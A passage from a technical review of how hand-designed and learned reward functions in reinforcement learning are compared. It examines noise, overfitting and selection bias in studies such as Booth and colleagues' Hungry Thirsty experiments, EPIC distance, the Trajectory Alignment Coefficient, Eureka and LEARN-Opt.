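However, noise alone also lowers such correlations. A natural control would be to rank the same rewards twice in the *same* context, with new seeds the second time. Booth and colleagues report no such control in the paper or its appendix, which reruns only selected rewards. In the invented example of the twenty tuned rewards, with ten seeds per reward, two rankings from the same environment would have a τ of about 0.51. Rankings from two different environments would have a τ of 0.18, compared with 0.26 if performance were measured perfectly. The true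 agreement in Hungry Thirsty is therefore probably higher than the table shows, but we can't tell by how much from the published figures. The grid may already contain an estimate of the noise, because it includes rewards such as [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and its exact double, [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 1]. Doubling the reward would not change how Q-learning behaves when its table starts at zero, so any difference between their scores would come from chance.

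The algorithm comparisons also use a small sample. With 107 rewards, chance can move τ by about 0.13 in either direction when the rankings are unrelated, so a value of −0.04 is compatible with no agreement or with some. With 5,196 rewards, chance moves τ by only about 0.02, which makes the published p-value of 0.07 for the τ of 0.04 hard to understand. The 107 rewards had also passed a check that removed many bad ones, and rankings tend to agree less when the easy cases are gone. They may still be the right set to study, since a designer mostly chooses between rewards that look reasonable.

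Noise can't explain all the reversals, because the large ones held up over 1,000 new runs. The experiments show that a reward can be overfit to a discount factor, a learning rate or an algorithm, and that a ranking found in one learning context need not hold in another. It is much less clear how often this happens elsewhere, because Hungry Thirsty is one small grid world and no designer would search a grid of constants with so many strange combinations.

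When a hand-designed reward is compared with a learned one, the hand-designed reward has an advantage if all agents train with the algorithm and hyperparameters its designer used for tuning, but may be at a disadvantage if they train with different ones.

### New agents on learned rewards

Learned rewards can fail in the same way. When an algorithm learns a reward from preferences, an agent usually trains at the same time and supplies the clips that people compare. Researchers then often report how well this original agent performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the finished reward and trained new agents on it from scratch.

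McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A program generated the preferences by applying the Bradley–Terry model to a known true reward, so human carelessness and inconsistency played no part. They learned ten rewards per condition, each from 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, and trained five new agents on each reward. The new agents had the same learning algorithm, hyperparameters and environment as the original agent.

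The conditions varied how long the original agent trained, up to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. Original agents that trained longer performed better, but new agents trained on the resulting rewards performed worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons are the cause. In a run with 8 million steps, the clips came overwhelmingly from an agent that already ran well, so they provided little information for scoring the clumsy movements that every new agent starts with. In a run with 1 million steps, the clips covered good and bad running more evenly.

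McKinney and colleagues found another cause of poor performance in retrained agents using a grid world with two rooms, where the true reward is for staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the reward network had few examples from the outer room and sometimes wrongly gave high values to places in it. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, some with returns near zero. Averaging five reward networks reduced these false high values, and every new agent then did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so their performance alone would not have shown the benefit of averaging.

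This is a small body of evidence. The effect of longer training did not appear in a simpler grid world, and McKinney and colleagues doubt whether their remedies would carry over to larger tasks. But the test was also mild, because Booth and colleagues changed the algorithm or its hyperparameters, whereas retraining from scratch was enough to produce failures in these experiments.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, report a similar failure with rewards learned from demonstrations. In a simulated maze, agents that trained alongside two rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning had average true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the same two learned rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. New agents trained on a reward learned from preferences did much better, with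 −5.6 in the same maze and −5.0 in a version with the wall in a different place, where agents trained on the true reward got −6.6. So some learned rewards, but not all, share this weakness with hand-designed ones.

Many comparisons between learned and hand-designed rewards may hide this weakness. An agent trained on a hand-designed reward normally starts from scratch with the final constants. If the result for the learned reward comes from the original agent, that agent trained on a reward that kept changing as it improved, using new preference comparisons of its latest behaviour. McKinney and colleagues accept that this is a good result for someone who only wants a working policy, but they argue that such a method has learned a policy from preferences and hasn't been shown to be able to learn a reward.

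### EPIC distance

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward. Retraining also tests the reward only in the situations the agent reaches. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, so the error stays hidden unless A is blocked and the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. They propose comparing the reward functions directly, using *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

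The calculation has to ignore differences that don't affect the best policy, such as a positive scaling factor. Another such difference is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Along a path these additions cancel out, apart from a term that depends only on where the agent starts.

EPIC first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

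C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently at random. If shaping has raised the reward for arriving at s′, it has lowered the average reward for leaving s′ to match, and the formula adds the two together. The next step is to draw a sample of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*, and calculate C on it for both reward functions. If ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of numbers, the distance is

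D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards have distance 0, and exactly opposite ones have distance 1.

In Hungry Thirsty the reward depends only on the agent's condition, so the first step only shifts and rescales the constants. The distance between two rewards then depends only on the correlation between their constants, weighted by how often each condition occurs in the sample. With equal weights, Singh and colleagues' best reward, [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5], is 0.21 from the task metric. The designer's failed first attempt, [−1, 0.8, 0.5, 1], is 0.48 away, so the distance ranks the two rewards correctly.

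But agents trained on rewards with an EPIC distance of 0 can still perform very differently. In the same domain, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] are both shifted and rescaled versions of the task metric, so their EPIC distance from it, and from each other, is exactly 0. In the 1,000-run tests at γ = 0.99, Q-learning agents averaged 49 steps without hunger per episode with one and 9 with the other. Designers who tune constants are often trying to make the task easier to learn without changing it. EPIC can help check whether a reward describes the right task, but testing whether the reward makes that task easier to learn still requires retraining.

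The attraction of EPIC is a guarantee about environments that nobody has tested. Suppose an agent follows the best policy for reward B when the true reward is A. Its *regret* is the return it loses by not following the best policy for A. Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16 K ‖A‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖A‖ is the typical size of the rewards in A. K is a number large enough that neither best policy makes any transition, at any time step, more than K times as often as the coverage distribution contains it. The bound holds for any rules of movement between the states, provided that the coverage is wide enough.

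The bound is very loose in practice. Even with K = 1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.05 allows a loss of 80 times the typical reward, and K is usually far greater than 1. *STARC* (2023) argues that the loss should be judged relative to the total reward available, and proves that EPIC gives no bound of that kind. A large distance does not imply a large loss either. Gleave and colleagues point out that if every action leads to the same random outcome, all policies do equally well whatever the reward.

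The choice of transitions also affects the measured distance between rewards. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true one except near one spot, far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. On transitions from an agent moving at random, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, although agents trained on Mirage failed badly. Adding transitions from an expert raised the distance to 0.397 because the mixture included more visits to that spot.

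EPIC has another problem that particularly affects learned rewards. Because it draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates rewards on impossible moves, such as a robot jumping across a room. A hand-written formula usually still gives a sensible number for these, but a neural network that has never seen such a move may return almost anything. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) tested this on a simulated robot arm in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. EPIC rated a reward learned from preferences as slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted to numerical labels (0.165 against 0.182, with random actions). But agents trained on the preference-based reward had an average return of only 32.8, against 82.3 for the other. Their alternative to EPIC uses a model of the environment to stay close to possible moves, and it ranked the two rewards correctly. It assumes that the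 environment will keep working the same way, and it becomes sensitive to noise where neighbouring moves all earn nearly the same reward.

All of these distances need a trusted reward to measure from. Benchmarks often have one, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* is among the studies that use EPIC. When no trusted reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in to a large set of human data, or checking whether rewards learned by different methods cluster together. Neither helps much when the question is whether the hand-designed reward or the learned one is right. If the hand-designed reward serves as the reference, its distance is zero by definition and the learned reward can at best tie. The task metric would be a more neutral reference, but it has to be expressed as a reward for single steps, and Booth and colleagues note that not every metric can be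 expressed that way.

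## Studies of people designing rewards

A hand-designed reward can be overfit to a test only if its designer changes the constants after seeing how the agent performs, and almost everyone seems to do this. In Booth and colleagues' survey, 22 of 24 practitioners (92%) reported doing so. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found the same habit in research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the authors. Eight teams described how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably.

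Both samples are small. Even if they were random, 22 out of 24 would be compatible with a true share of about 74% to 98%, and eight out of eight with a share as low as 70%. Neither was random, and researchers who agree to discuss their reward design may be more candid about it than those who don't reply. The two papers also share three authors, and the later one cites the driving result as covering all the surveyed publications, when it covers eight of 19. Still, tuning could be rare only if the people who didn't answer were very different from those who did.

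Knox and colleagues warn that a comparison of learning algorithms will tend to favour the one the designer used while tuning. They also suspect that designers train the final agent for longer than the agents they tuned with, so the reward's constants may suit a shorter run than the published one. They accept tuning when it adjusts a shaping reward that the designer keeps separate from the statement of the task, or when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task is.

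Tuning does catch faults that show up in the agent's behaviour. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already spotted and removed them. But when they calculated the total reward for two imagined trips, seven of the nine reward functions they could check gave more to a car that crashes halfway than to one that stays parked. For the other two they worked out the success probability p at which the reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

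G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip. By a rough estimate, none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was written for a racing game.

Designers may settle on a mild collision penalty during tuning because it helps the agent learn. If the penalty is large, an agent that drives badly can learn that not moving is best and then never improve. Knox and colleagues point out that the workable penalty depends on how well the agent currently drives, and should grow as the agent improves. A penalty tuned on a partly trained agent is therefore fitted to that agent's skill as well as to the driving task.

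### Thirty people and one grid world

Booth and colleagues observed 30 people from four US research universities as they designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Each participant had an hour and was asked to think aloud. Participants chose the four reward constants, a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, and had to train at least three agents. They were paid $40, plus $10 if an agent that the researchers later trained with their submitted settings was among the ten best. The researchers call the participants experts, though passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. The group consisted of 17 doctoral students, one postdoctoral researcher, five master's students and seven undergraduates.

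Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and only two kept their first. Nearly all (97%) used rewards that differed from the task metric, although every available algorithm could learn from it directly. Half the participants named a specific fault at least once before changing a constant. Others relied on rules of thumb, and one had heard that reward scaling is "pretty important".

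Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by calculating its best policy with value iteration, a planning method that needs no training runs. They called a reward valid for a given placement of food and water if this policy did as well on the task metric as any policy could. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) were valid, but only 14 (47%) were valid with them as far apart as possible. The first 12 participants struggled with the larger grid, which the researchers then dropped, and only four of those 12 rewards were valid for the longest distance.

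Part of this may come from which placements the participants happened to see. Only four of the twelve random placements put food and water in opposite corners, so someone who trained the minimum of three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing one. That person could tune the reward carefully, watch the agent succeed every time, and still submit a reward that fails in a third of the environments it was meant for.

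Booth and colleagues mostly blame the habit of setting each constant by how good its condition looks on its own, which participants did in 83% of the sessions. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that being both is worst, and that "Being ¬T is better than being ¬H", where ¬ means "not". The resulting reward was [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. This ranks the four conditions sensibly, but the agent maximises a sum over many steps, so the best policy is to stay at the water and drink, as with [−1, 0.8, 0.5, 1] in the earlier example.

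Only 30% of participants remarked on how rewards add up over time, and noticing this did not always prevent mistakes. One of them said that "A positive reward for H ∧ ¬T is not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The same person submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which gives a reward of 0.5 per step for exactly that condition. This reward function was valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but not when they were in opposite ones.

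A reward can be invalid without being overfit. A designer who misunderstands what the agent maximises will make the same mistake however many environments she sees, and a fresh test will show that the reward is bad. But the two problems can occur together. When a reward describes the task wrongly, a good score in tuning depends on an easy layout or on an agent that hasn't yet found the behaviour that earns more reward, and these conditions may not recur in the final test.

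### How much of the 68% is chance?

The study's best-known result is that 68% of participants overfit their rewards. Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on every reward each participant had tried, using each of three standard algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C) for 5,000 episodes instead of the algorithms the participants had chosen. They counted a participant as overfitting if any other reward the participant had tried beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 steps without hunger, summed over training, under any one of the three algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid for the easy placements met this condition.

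Spread over 5,000 episodes, the threshold is only four steps out of 200. It is also a fixed number rather than a statistical test. A participant with four rewards has nine chances to exceed it, because each of the three rejected rewards is compared with the submitted one under three algorithms. The table gives the probability that this participant is counted as overfitting when all four rewards are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed chance.

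| Standard deviation of a single run (steps per episode) | Counted as overfitting by luck alone |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 12 | 82% |

The result therefore depends heavily on how noisy the runs were, and some seem to have been very noisy. The reward that worked with DDQN and failed with A2C first scored 46 steps per episode with DDQN, but only about 28 when Booth and colleagues retested it. Some fall is expected because the case was picked for being extreme, but this one is too large if single runs vary by only eight steps. But rewards that never work score near zero every time, so many of the comparisons would have had little noise. A good part of the 68% could be luck, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much.

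Some of the gaps are too large for luck to be a good explanation. For example, one participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged about 28 steps per episode with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 0.2.

The criterion is hard to meet even without noise. If the three algorithms ranked four rewards in unrelated orders, a participant who chose the best reward for one algorithm would have a 1 in 16 chance that it was also the best for the other two. Participants' bonuses depended on a new agent trained with their own algorithm, so the bonus gave them no reason to try to meet the criterion. In Whiteson and colleagues' terms, a reward that works only with that algorithm may be well fitted to its target.

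The 68% figure is also not a full test of the paper's definition of overfitting, because the criterion ignores how the rewards compared in the context where the participant tuned them. A participant whose submitted reward was worse than an earlier attempt under every algorithm, including the one used for tuning, would count as overfitting. A safer reading is that 68% of participants had already tried a reward that scored at least somewhat better than the one they submitted with one of three common algorithms. This is still useful when comparing the submitted reward with a learned one, because changing the algorithm could noticeably change the hand-designed reward's result.

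### Several environments at once, or one at a time

Testing a hand-designed reward in environments its designer never saw measures more directly how well it carries over. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) gave people five environments and compared two ways of working. In joint design, the usual method, a participant looked for one set of weights that produced the right behaviour in all five. In separate design, the participant found weights for one environment at a time, and a program combined them by inverse reward design. The researchers then measured regret, the true reward lost, in 100 new environments.

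In the first experiment, 30 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, moved sliders to set the value of different kinds of terrain in a grid world. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Across the two tasks, separate design took 51.4% less time on average, and its rewards had 69.8% less regret in the new environments.

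Some of this advantage could come from the program that combines the weights, so Ratner and colleagues also applied the same kind of inference to the jointly designed rewards. This reduced the regret of those rewards in the grid world, but separate design was still significantly better in both tasks. Everyone in the grid world task did the separate version first, so any benefit from practice would have favored joint design.

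The same people, working with the same five environments, thus designed rewards of quite different quality depending on the procedure they used. A finding that a learned reward beats a hand-designed one therefore applies only to the design procedure tested, and joint design may be a weak one. In follow-up experiments with 240 more participants, however, separate design did about as well as joint design when each environment contained all five kinds of terrain or only two, and it did better when each contained three or four.

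The follow-ups also found that easy environments are poor places to tune rewards. Ratner and colleagues measured how many different reward functions would produce the desired path in a given environment. When many did, people found one faster, but their rewards had higher regret in new environments. If almost any weights produce the right path, getting that path is weak evidence that the weights are right. In the terms of the earlier worked example, quick success in such an environment may come largely from environment fit and only a little from quality that carries over.

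The experiments leave out much of what makes reward tuning noisy. A planner computed the best path for each set of weights, so there was no training and no variation between random seeds. Participants, who were online workers rather than practitioners, also saw the path they should aim for, whereas real designers have to decide for themselves what good behaviour looks like.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, looked at which environment the designer should see next. In ordinary practice she revises the reward whenever she comes across a failure, possibly after the robot is already in use. Their program looks for informative environments in advance. It keeps a probability distribution over the true weights w, based on the designer's choices so far, and scores each candidate environment M by

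information(M) = H(w) − expected H(w after a revision in M)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The program shows the designer the environment with the highest score, and she revises her reward to work there.

In the test task, a car on a simplified motorway had to merge into the left lane past two other cars and two traffic cones. The program proposed environments from a development set of about 274,000, and He and Dragan scored the resulting rewards on a separate set of deployment environments with a different mix of situations. With simulated designers, the program's choices led to lower regret than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the closest obstacles. The test favoured the program because the simulated designers followed the same kind of probability model that the program used to interpret them.

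He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing environments. This part had no true reward, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules in the deployment environments, such as rules against collisions, leaving the road and uncomfortable acceleration. They used the rules only for evaluation. The program's choices led to the fewest violations on average. Some of the environments it found were nearly empty roads that a designer would probably have skipped as too easy. In others the car narrowly missed an obstacle. The experts rated this as bad driving, but it broke none of the seven rules, so the violation count missed part of what they wanted.

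Both papers improve hand design by changing what the designer sees, which makes it harder to measure tuning by counting her attempts. Four rounds on well-chosen environments may improve a reward as much as many more rounds on random ones. If only one side of a comparison has a tool for finding its failures, giving both sides the same number of training runs would not make their tuning equal.

### Feedback from ranked trajectories

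Designers could also tune without looking at trained agents at all. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose scoring a reward function by whether it ranks recorded behaviour the way a person does. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is Kendall's τ_b applied to trajectories, the recorded sequences of states and actions. The person says which trajectory in each pair is better, and the computer adds up the discounted reward along both. The coefficient is

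(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y those that only the person does.

Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% risk of crashing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, more than staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The three outcomes and the risky trip form six pairs, and the reward function agrees with such a person on five of them and disagrees on one. The coefficient is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, and it can be calculated without training an agent.

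In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, four times in each of three conditions. In every condition, they had a ranking of 12 trajectories from a supposed domain expert. With only this ranking and the reward functions, they picked the function that trains better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked it 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. They also reported less mental effort with the coefficient.

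However, the choices were between rewards that performed very differently. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward ended up with fewer than two steps without hunger per episode, compared with 30 to 52 for agents trained on the better one. The study shows that the coefficient helps people avoid rewards that fail almost completely. Tuning often involves smaller differences between rewards that all more or less work, and the study provides little evidence about those.

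Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) studied tuning itself in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. One researcher had marked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change of weights, all participants saw the total reward for each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers trained agents only after the session, with five seeds per participant.

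The lander landed on the pad in 63% of test episodes with rewards from the group that had the coefficient, against 20% with rewards from the other five participants. The difference is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible with five people only if one reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. The group is so small that a second successful reward would have doubled its average. The reference reward for Lunar Lander succeeded in every test episode, well above either group's average.

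Getting feedback without training an agent also encourages more attempts. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, while those in Booth and colleagues' hour-long sessions tried about four reward functions. But a designer who makes fifty changes without training an agent can't choose a reward because it got a lucky random seed, or fit it to the quirks of one learning algorithm. Selection among training runs therefore doesn't inflate the average score of agents later trained with her reward.

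Designers in both studies, however, still received information about the task metric through the labels. The 2025 study had no domain expert, and Muslimani and colleagues ranked the 12 trajectories by the task metric. In the 2026 study a person made the judgements but gave priority to landing on the pad, which the final test measured. If a competing method has no access to such labels, the comparison is still uneven.

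A designer can also still fit her reward to one layout of the environment. The 12 ranked trajectories in Hungry Thirsty all came from a single layout with food and water in neighbouring corners. A reward that fails only when food and water are far apart could get a good coefficient on those trajectories, and this was the most common kind of failure among the rewards submitted in Booth and colleagues' study. A designer can also fit her weights to the particular trajectories she has. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and using 25 trajectories raised the correlation to 0.93.

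She gives up any sign of whether an agent can learn from the reward. The coefficient is unaffected by positive scaling and, for trajectories of equal length, by adding a constant to every step. So it can't distinguish [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] from [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1], the two rewards that had an EPIC distance of 0 but gave 49 and 9 steps without hunger. Someone who tunes by the coefficient alone may need a few training runs at the end to choose between rewards like these, and that choice brings back some selection bias.

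The method makes it easier to give the designer and a learning program the same information, because the program can fit a reward to the labelled pairs that the designer sees. Muslimani and colleagues tried this in Lunar Lander by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. The learned weights succeeded in 70% of test episodes, significantly more often than weights that people had tuned without the coefficient and about as often as weights they had tuned with it. But the program learned from all 148 pairs, while the participants had watched 15. The researchers also searched over learning rates and batch sizes for the program, so the learned reward had the advantage in data and tuning.

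## Published comparisons of hand-designed and learned rewards

In the studies of designers, the researchers logged the rewards that participants tried. Published comparisons of hand-designed and learned rewards seldom include such a log, at least for the hand-designed side. To judge a comparison, readers need to know who tuned the hand-designed reward and for how long, and how many attempts the learned side had. They also need to know which measure the researchers used to pick the winner, which measure they reported, and whether the final test used fresh seeds or environments.

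The table gives these details for six papers. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) inferred a designer's goal from the reward she wrote. Three papers compare machine-written rewards with those shipped with a simulator: Ma and colleagues; Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*; and Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. *ROOT* and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compare automated methods with one another.

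| Paper | Hand-designed side | Other side's attempts | Winner picked by | Results reported by | Fresh seeds or environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Random weights, or weights the researchers set | At least 6 planners | Preliminary comparison | Share of runs that touch lava | New maps |
| Ma and colleagues | Shipped reward, tuning time not stated | 400 programs per task | Task metric | Task metric | Five final runs, seeds not stated |
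| Cardenoso and Caarls | Shipped reward, tuning time not reported | 400 programs per task | Machine-written metrics, then task metric | Task metric | Four fresh seeds, same environments |
| Lee and colleagues | Shipped reward, tuning time not stated | 20 or 40 programs per search | GPT-5, from video | GPT-4.1 ratings and success rate | Not stated |
| *ROOT* | None | Differs by method | Descriptions of video | Simulator measurements, model ratings, human choices | No retraining |
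| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | None | 40 training runs per search, 4 for one method | Reference reward, success rate or video | Benchmark score | Not reported |

### Hand-designed rewards as the score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a problem with the choice of score. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, the researchers compared agents trained on rewards learned from people's preferences with agents trained directly on the benchmarks' own rewards. They scored both groups by the benchmarks' rewards, which the first group had no access to.

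The second group of agents therefore trained on the same quantity the researchers reported. On such a test, a learned reward can score higher only by making the task easier to learn. If the people who give preferences care about something the hand-designed reward omits, such as a steady gait, satisfying them may lower the score. Ma and colleagues later found a similar conflict with a task metric. They used a person's written comments to revise the reward for a running humanoid, and the new agent ran a bit more slowly than the one trained on their best previous reward. A large majority of the 20 people who watched both agents preferred the slower one.

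Christiano and colleagues tested whether human preferences could replace a reward that the agent couldn't see, so matching the performance of agents trained on that reward was already a success. With 700 human comparisons, their agents came close to those trained on the benchmark's reward on most of the robot tasks. With a four-legged walker, their agents did better, even when scored by the benchmark's reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. This instruction, itself a form of reward design, helped the robot learn more than the similar bonus in the benchmark's reward did.

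"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes training a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The benchmark had no reward for backflips, so the researchers wrote one for comparison, and viewers had to judge the two results by eye. The same researchers had invented the rival method, and they decided when the hand-designed reward was good enough. The backflip is a good demonstration that preferences can teach a behavior whose reward is hard to write down, but it is very weak evidence about what a determined designer could have achieved.

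### Terrain the designer never saw

To infer the designer's goal, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues need a model of how she chooses her reward, a weighted sum with weights v. A planner finds the path that v produces on the training map, the one she had in mind, and φ(v) lists that path's totals, such as the number of steps on grass and on dirt. If her true weights are w, the path is worth w · φ(v) to her. The model assumes that she tends to write weights that lead to paths she likes:

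P(v | w) = exp(β w · φ(v)) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the weights she could have written, and β expresses how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ(v)) / Z(w)

Computing Z exactly is impractical, so the researchers either use a sample of possible weights or treat the path as β demonstrations and apply inverse reinforcement learning.

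Suppose the training map has grass and dirt but no lava, and two guesses about her true weights differ only in the value of lava, 0 in one and −10 in the other. Every path on this map has a lava total of zero, so both guesses give the same exponential and the same Z, and the reward she wrote is equally likely under both. That reward is less likely under a guess that she likes grass, because it led the robot around the grass. The method learns something about grass but stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, whatever number her reward gives to lava.

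To plan cautiously, the robot then draws several sets of weights from P(w | v) and values each step by the least favourable set, so terrain with an uncertain weight gets a low value. In the test, lava covered 5% of the map, and robots that used inverse reward design touched it in far fewer runs than robots that took the written reward literally. The problem became much harder for both kinds of robot when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known terrain types.

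This test favours the inferred reward. The only new thing on the map is always harmful, so avoiding anything unfamiliar is always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the same robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. Their measure doesn't count whether the robot reaches its target, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The researchers had also compared at least six versions of the cautious planner on the same two kinds of problem and kept the best.

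The competing reward had no comparable help, because no designer tuned it or had the chance to add a penalty for unrecognised terrain. Its weights were random in the simpler experiments, and in the harder ones the researchers set them to 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The test maps were new, but that doesn't make the test neutral if the experimenter picks the kind of novelty that one method was built to handle. The experiment does support a narrower claim, that a robot should take into account which situations its reward was written for.

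### Hundreds of programs against one finished reward

Ma and colleagues ran five Eureka searches per task, each trying 80 reward programs, for a total of 400 programs per task. They describe the restarts as a way to find better maxima, which suggests that they kept the best of the five, though the main text doesn't say so explicitly. By the formula given earlier, going from 80 independent candidates to 400 raises the expected maximum only from 2.42 to 2.97 standard deviations above average.

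They then trained on each final reward five times, took the highest task metric among ten checkpoints from each run, and averaged the five maxima. If the seeds were new, which the main text doesn't state, this retraining should remove most of the luck in the search scores, but not any fit to the environments or the task metric, because those were the same as in the search.

Ma and colleagues used the human rewards unchanged, as written by the active researchers who designed the tasks. The learning algorithm's hyperparameters had already been tuned to make these official rewards work well, which gave the human rewards an advantage. The machine-written rewards did at least as well on all nine tasks from one benchmark and on 15 of 20 from the other, or 24 of 29 (83%) in total. Ma and colleagues report in the abstract that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of tasks, so that figure appears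 to include ties.

After the first round of sixteen programs, the machine-written rewards were still worse on average than the human ones. They moved ahead only after further rounds of revision and selection. The number of attempts alone doesn't explain the improvement, since 32 first attempts did worse than two rounds of sixteen. When Ma and colleagues started the search from the human reward, the result beat that reward on every task they tried. A search with access to the task metric could therefore improve on the human rewards. We can't tell from this comparison whether a person with the same metric and a few hundred training runs would have improved on them too.

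Cardenoso and Caarls check the effect of seeds more explicitly. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a language model writes both the reward programs and the metrics that rank them, so the search doesn't need the task metric. They ran ten searches on each of five robot tasks, with 40 programs per search, and did the same with a version of Eureka. Every training run within a search used the same seed. They then trained five agents on each final reward, one with that seed and four with seeds that no search had used. They call the result from the search seed peak performance and the result from the new seeds generalisation performance.

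The table shows the average forward speed of Ant, a four-legged runner. With the reward shipped with the simulator, Ant averaged 7.04 on the four fresh seeds.

| Source of the reward | Average of ten searches, search seed | Average of ten searches, fresh seeds | Best of ten, search seed | Best of ten, fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 5.28 | 5.55 | 7.39 | 7.82 |
| LEARN-Opt | 6.27 | 5.30 | 8.33 | 8.07 |
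| LEARN-Opt selecting by the task metric | 8.12 | 7.01 | 8.77 | 7.49 |

In the last row, the rewards averaged 8.12 on the search seed, above the shipped reward's 7.04. On fresh seeds they averaged 7.01, about the same as the shipped reward. The search seed might be an easy one for Ant, and the paper has no result for the shipped reward on that seed, which would have settled the question. But Eureka's rewards did slightly worse on that seed than on the others, so it doesn't seem to be easy in general. Cardenoso and Caarls suspect that LEARN-Opt overfits its rewards to the seed. They were surprised that Eureka often showed the opposite pattern, and the reason is unclear.

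On fresh seeds, the average result over ten searches was worse than the shipped reward's result in all five tasks, for both systems. Someone running a single search of 40 programs would therefore have done better, on average, by keeping the hand-designed reward. This doesn't contradict the Eureka paper, since Cardenoso and Caarls used a small, cheap language model, another simulator and a different learning algorithm. They conclude that users need to run several searches and keep the best.

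The best-of-ten figures have their own selection problem, because the researchers picked the best search by the same four-seed average they reported. If all ten rewards were equally good, this choice would add about 1.54 standard errors to the reported average, or roughly 0.3 for Ant. LEARN-Opt's lead on Ant is 1.03, so most of it should remain after correcting for this. In a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, LEARN-Opt leads 0.52 to 0.36, but selection could add 0.27, so that lead could be due to chance.

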